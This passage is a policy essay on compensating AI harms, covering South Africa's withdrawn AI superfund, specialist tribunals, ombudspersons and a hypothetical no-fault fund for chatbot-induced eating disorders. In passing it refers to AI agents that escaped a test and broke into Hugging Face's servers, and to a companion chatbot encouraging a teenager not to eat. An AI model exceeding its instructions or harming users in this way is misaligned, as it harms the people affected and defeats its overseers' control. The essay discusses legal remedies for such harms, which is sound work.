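In April 2026 South Africa's government briefly proposed an AI compensation fund. Its communications department published a draft AI policy on 10 April and invited comments until June. According to Webber Wentzel's *Draft national AI policy*, an AI ombudsperson would have let people challenge AI-driven decisions and seek redress. An "AI insurance superfund" would have compensated people and organisations harmed by AI when liability was difficult to determine.

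The superfund is modelled on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which is funded by a fuel levy. This is a strange model for compensation without fault, because although the Road Accident Fund pays in place of the driver, claimants must still prove that a driver was negligent, even if nobody can identify the driver. A similar AI fund could help someone who knew that one of four companies had been careless but could not prove which. It would not help the parents of the infant injured by a thoroughly tested household robot.

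DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) notes that the draft also did not say who would count as an affected person, how compensation would be calculated, or who would pay. The firm presumes that taxpayers would have paid, and doubts that South Africa's strained public finances could bear the cost.

The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, sixteen days after its publication, because its reference list contained fictitious sources. In a statement reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification". DLA Piper reports that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious.

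The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether the superfund was a good idea. Fasken expects the direction of policy to stay much the same, because the draft was based on a 2024 framework that remains in force.

### Specialist tribunals and ombudspersons

Other proposals would change who decides AI disputes without creating a fund. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, suggests a specialist tribunal whose members would understand how AI systems work and fail. Dominguez Braswell's article for Thomson Reuters, *Law at the speed of innovation*, describes several forms it could take.

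Dominguez Braswell hopes that a specialist tribunal could provide "faster, more precise guardrails" for AI. One possible model is the US workplace safety commission, which only applies rules that the Secretary of Labor writes. A similar AI tribunal would have no comprehensive federal law on AI to apply, so Congress would have to pass one or give the tribunal power to make rules. Dominguez Braswell also doubts that this model could cope with the breadth of AI.

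Alternatively, the tribunal could decide private disputes if both sides agreed. This would resemble arbitration and avoid most of the constitutional limits on tribunals. It would suit two businesses that want a quick decision about a faulty AI agent, but a company that expected to lose to a customer would have little reason to agree.

Dominguez Braswell also suggests the reverse of a referral, in which ordinary courts could send technical questions to the tribunal for a non-binding answer. A judge might ask how many times an expert should repeat a conversation before concluding that a chatbot rarely gives a dangerous reply. The answer would improve the evidence, and the judge could still set a binding precedent.

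Badri Narayanan proposes an AI ombudsperson for Canada, along with clearer liability laws and a national platform for reporting AI incidents. An ombudsperson could help people who cannot investigate for themselves, such as a loan applicant rejected by an automated system. But anyone seeking enforceable compensation would still need a court or tribunal, unless legislation let the ombudsperson order it.

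People also cannot complain about a system they don't know exists. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, and the public learned of it only in October 2018. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to a regulator about breaches of the Act and gives them a right to an explanation of some important decisions based on high-risk systems, but neither right includes compensation.

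| Proposal | Who decides | Under what law | Who pays | Could it set general rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran's sandbox scheme | Not specified | A new no-fault scheme | The state, perhaps with companies | Not specified |
| Haykel's fund | Fund administrators | A schedule of covered harms | AI companies | Only if they also write the schedule |
| South Africa's superfund | Not specified | Legislation still to come | Not specified | Not specified |
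| AI ombudsperson | The ombudsperson | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Normally no |
| Tribunal like the safety commission | Specialist judges | Rules from another body | The losing party | No |
| Tribunal by agreement | Specialist judges | Existing law | The losing party | No |
| Technical advice to courts | An ordinary court | Existing law | The losing party | The court could, through precedent |

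Only the funds would change what the injured person has to prove. A specialist tribunal applying existing law might understand the Hugging Face intrusion better than an ordinary judge, but it would still have to dismiss a claim under the hacking statutes if nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. A fund that covered intrusions by AI agents could pay Hugging Face regardless of what anyone knew.

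### A chatbot claim without fault

Consider again the teenager whose companion chatbot encouraged them to stop eating. Suppose that a legislature has created a fund for injuries from companion chatbots, paid for by a levy on the companies, and that its table contains this entry:

A no-fault compensation scheme could cover an eating disorder that a doctor diagnoses in a user under 18, if a chatbot repeatedly encouraged the user not to eat and the symptoms began within six months of the first such message.

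In a lawsuit, the family might have to prove that the company was careless or that the chatbot was defective, as the families now suing OpenAI are trying to do. A claim to the fund would not require proof of either, so the fund's decision-maker would not need the company's safety tests or an expert on safer designs. It also would not matter whether anyone at the company had read the messages.

The decision-maker would still have to interpret the entry. They might have to decide whether a general-purpose assistant that the teenager treated as a friend was a "companion chatbot", or whether its praise for skipping breakfast "encouraged" the teenager not to eat. These words are as open to argument as "representative" was in Dana Reyes's case.

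If the claim fits the entry, the decision-maker presumes that the chatbot caused the illness. The fund could rebut this with medical records showing that the disorder began a year before the teenager installed the app. If the symptoms began after eight months instead of six, the presumption would not apply, and the family would have to prove causation under something like the *Althen* test. A psychiatrist could explain how constant approval might turn a diet into an illness, and the family might use the chat history to show that the teenager started skipping meals soon after the chatbot first suggested it.

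The same chat history could have a different explanation, because a teenager who is already becoming ill may steer conversations towards food and the chatbot may simply agree. The illness may have shaped the exchange from the beginning, whereas a vaccine record gives the date of a dose that the patient's illness did not influence. The family would not have to rule out every other cause, but showing that the messages came first would not be enough.

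A broadly written entry could make the fund pay many people whom the AI did not harm. Suppose a million teenagers use the app, 1% of them would develop an eating disorder in a given year anyway, and the chatbot causes 1,000 further cases. An entry covering every young user with an eating disorder would then pay 11,000 people, though the chatbot had harmed only about 9% of them. At $100,000 each, the payments would total $1.1 billion.

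Suppose the chatbot repeatedly encouraged 20,000 of these users not to eat. If 1% of them would have become ill anyway and the messages caused another 300 cases, 500 people would receive compensation under the narrower entry. The presumption would be right for 60% of them, and the cost would fall to $50 million. But the other 700 people the chatbot harmed would have to prove causation individually.

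These figures are invented, and the real ones would be difficult to find. The 20,000 teenagers were probably at higher risk before they used the chatbot, so researchers would need to compare them with similar teenagers who never used it. Whoever wrote the list would have to decide for all claimants whether the chatbot added to that risk, using better evidence than a single claimant could afford.

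### Objections to a no-fault fund

Haykel warns that companies may spend too little on safety if a collective fund pays for the harm. If every company pays the same levy per user, a company that halves the injuries from its chatbot saves almost nothing. This risk matters more for chatbots than for vaccines, because a regulator has to approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it, and most chatbots need no such approval.

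The fund could charge companies more if their products cause more claims, as insurers do with drivers. It could also pay victims first and then recover the money from the company, as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund does with polluters. Under this arrangement, the teenager's family would be paid within months, and the fund's lawyers would argue with the company about fault. The difficult legal questions would return, but both sides could afford to argue them properly, and a court could give a binding answer without making the family wait.

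Haykel mentions another compromise, used in the twelve American states with no-fault car insurance, which pays for ordinary injuries but lets people sue over severe ones. An AI fund could likewise pay small claims automatically and leave deaths and catastrophic injuries to the courts. That would preserve the threat of a large judgment, although the worst-affected families would again face years of litigation.

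The cost of a fund could also be hard to predict or control. The vaccine programme has good data on the products it covers: manufacturers distributed about 5.7 billion doses between 2006 and 2024, and the programme has compensated about two people for every million doses. Nobody has comparable figures for harmful conversations with chatbots. Without them, the levy could be too low to keep the fund from running out of money, or high enough to make harmless products needlessly expensive.

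Haykel suggests that the federal government collect reports of AI incidents and that pilots begin in narrow areas, such as financial agents. Caps on individual awards would also help, but would shift part of the loss back to victims. Membership would probably have to be compulsory, because otherwise the companies with the safest products would leave and contributions would keep rising for the rest.

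The most difficult objection to using a list for AI is that it covers only the harms somebody thought to include. A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour for millions of users in a day, but lists can be slow to update, even for vaccines. In May 2026, more than five years after their introduction, COVID-19 vaccines were still outside the main compensation programme, and adding them would have required an act of Congress and new regulations.

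Someone drafting a list of covered harms in 2024 might have included unauthorised payments and false statements to customers, but would have been much less likely to include AI agents that escape from a test and break into another company's servers. A broader entry, such as "any loss that an AI agent causes by exceeding its instructions", would have covered that intrusion. But it would also cover many trivial mistakes, and the decision-maker would have to work out case by case what each agent's instructions had allowed. A procedure for unlisted harms, like the one in *Althen*, reduces the problem of harms missing from the list, and so does keeping ordinary lawsuits for whatever the fund doesn't cover.
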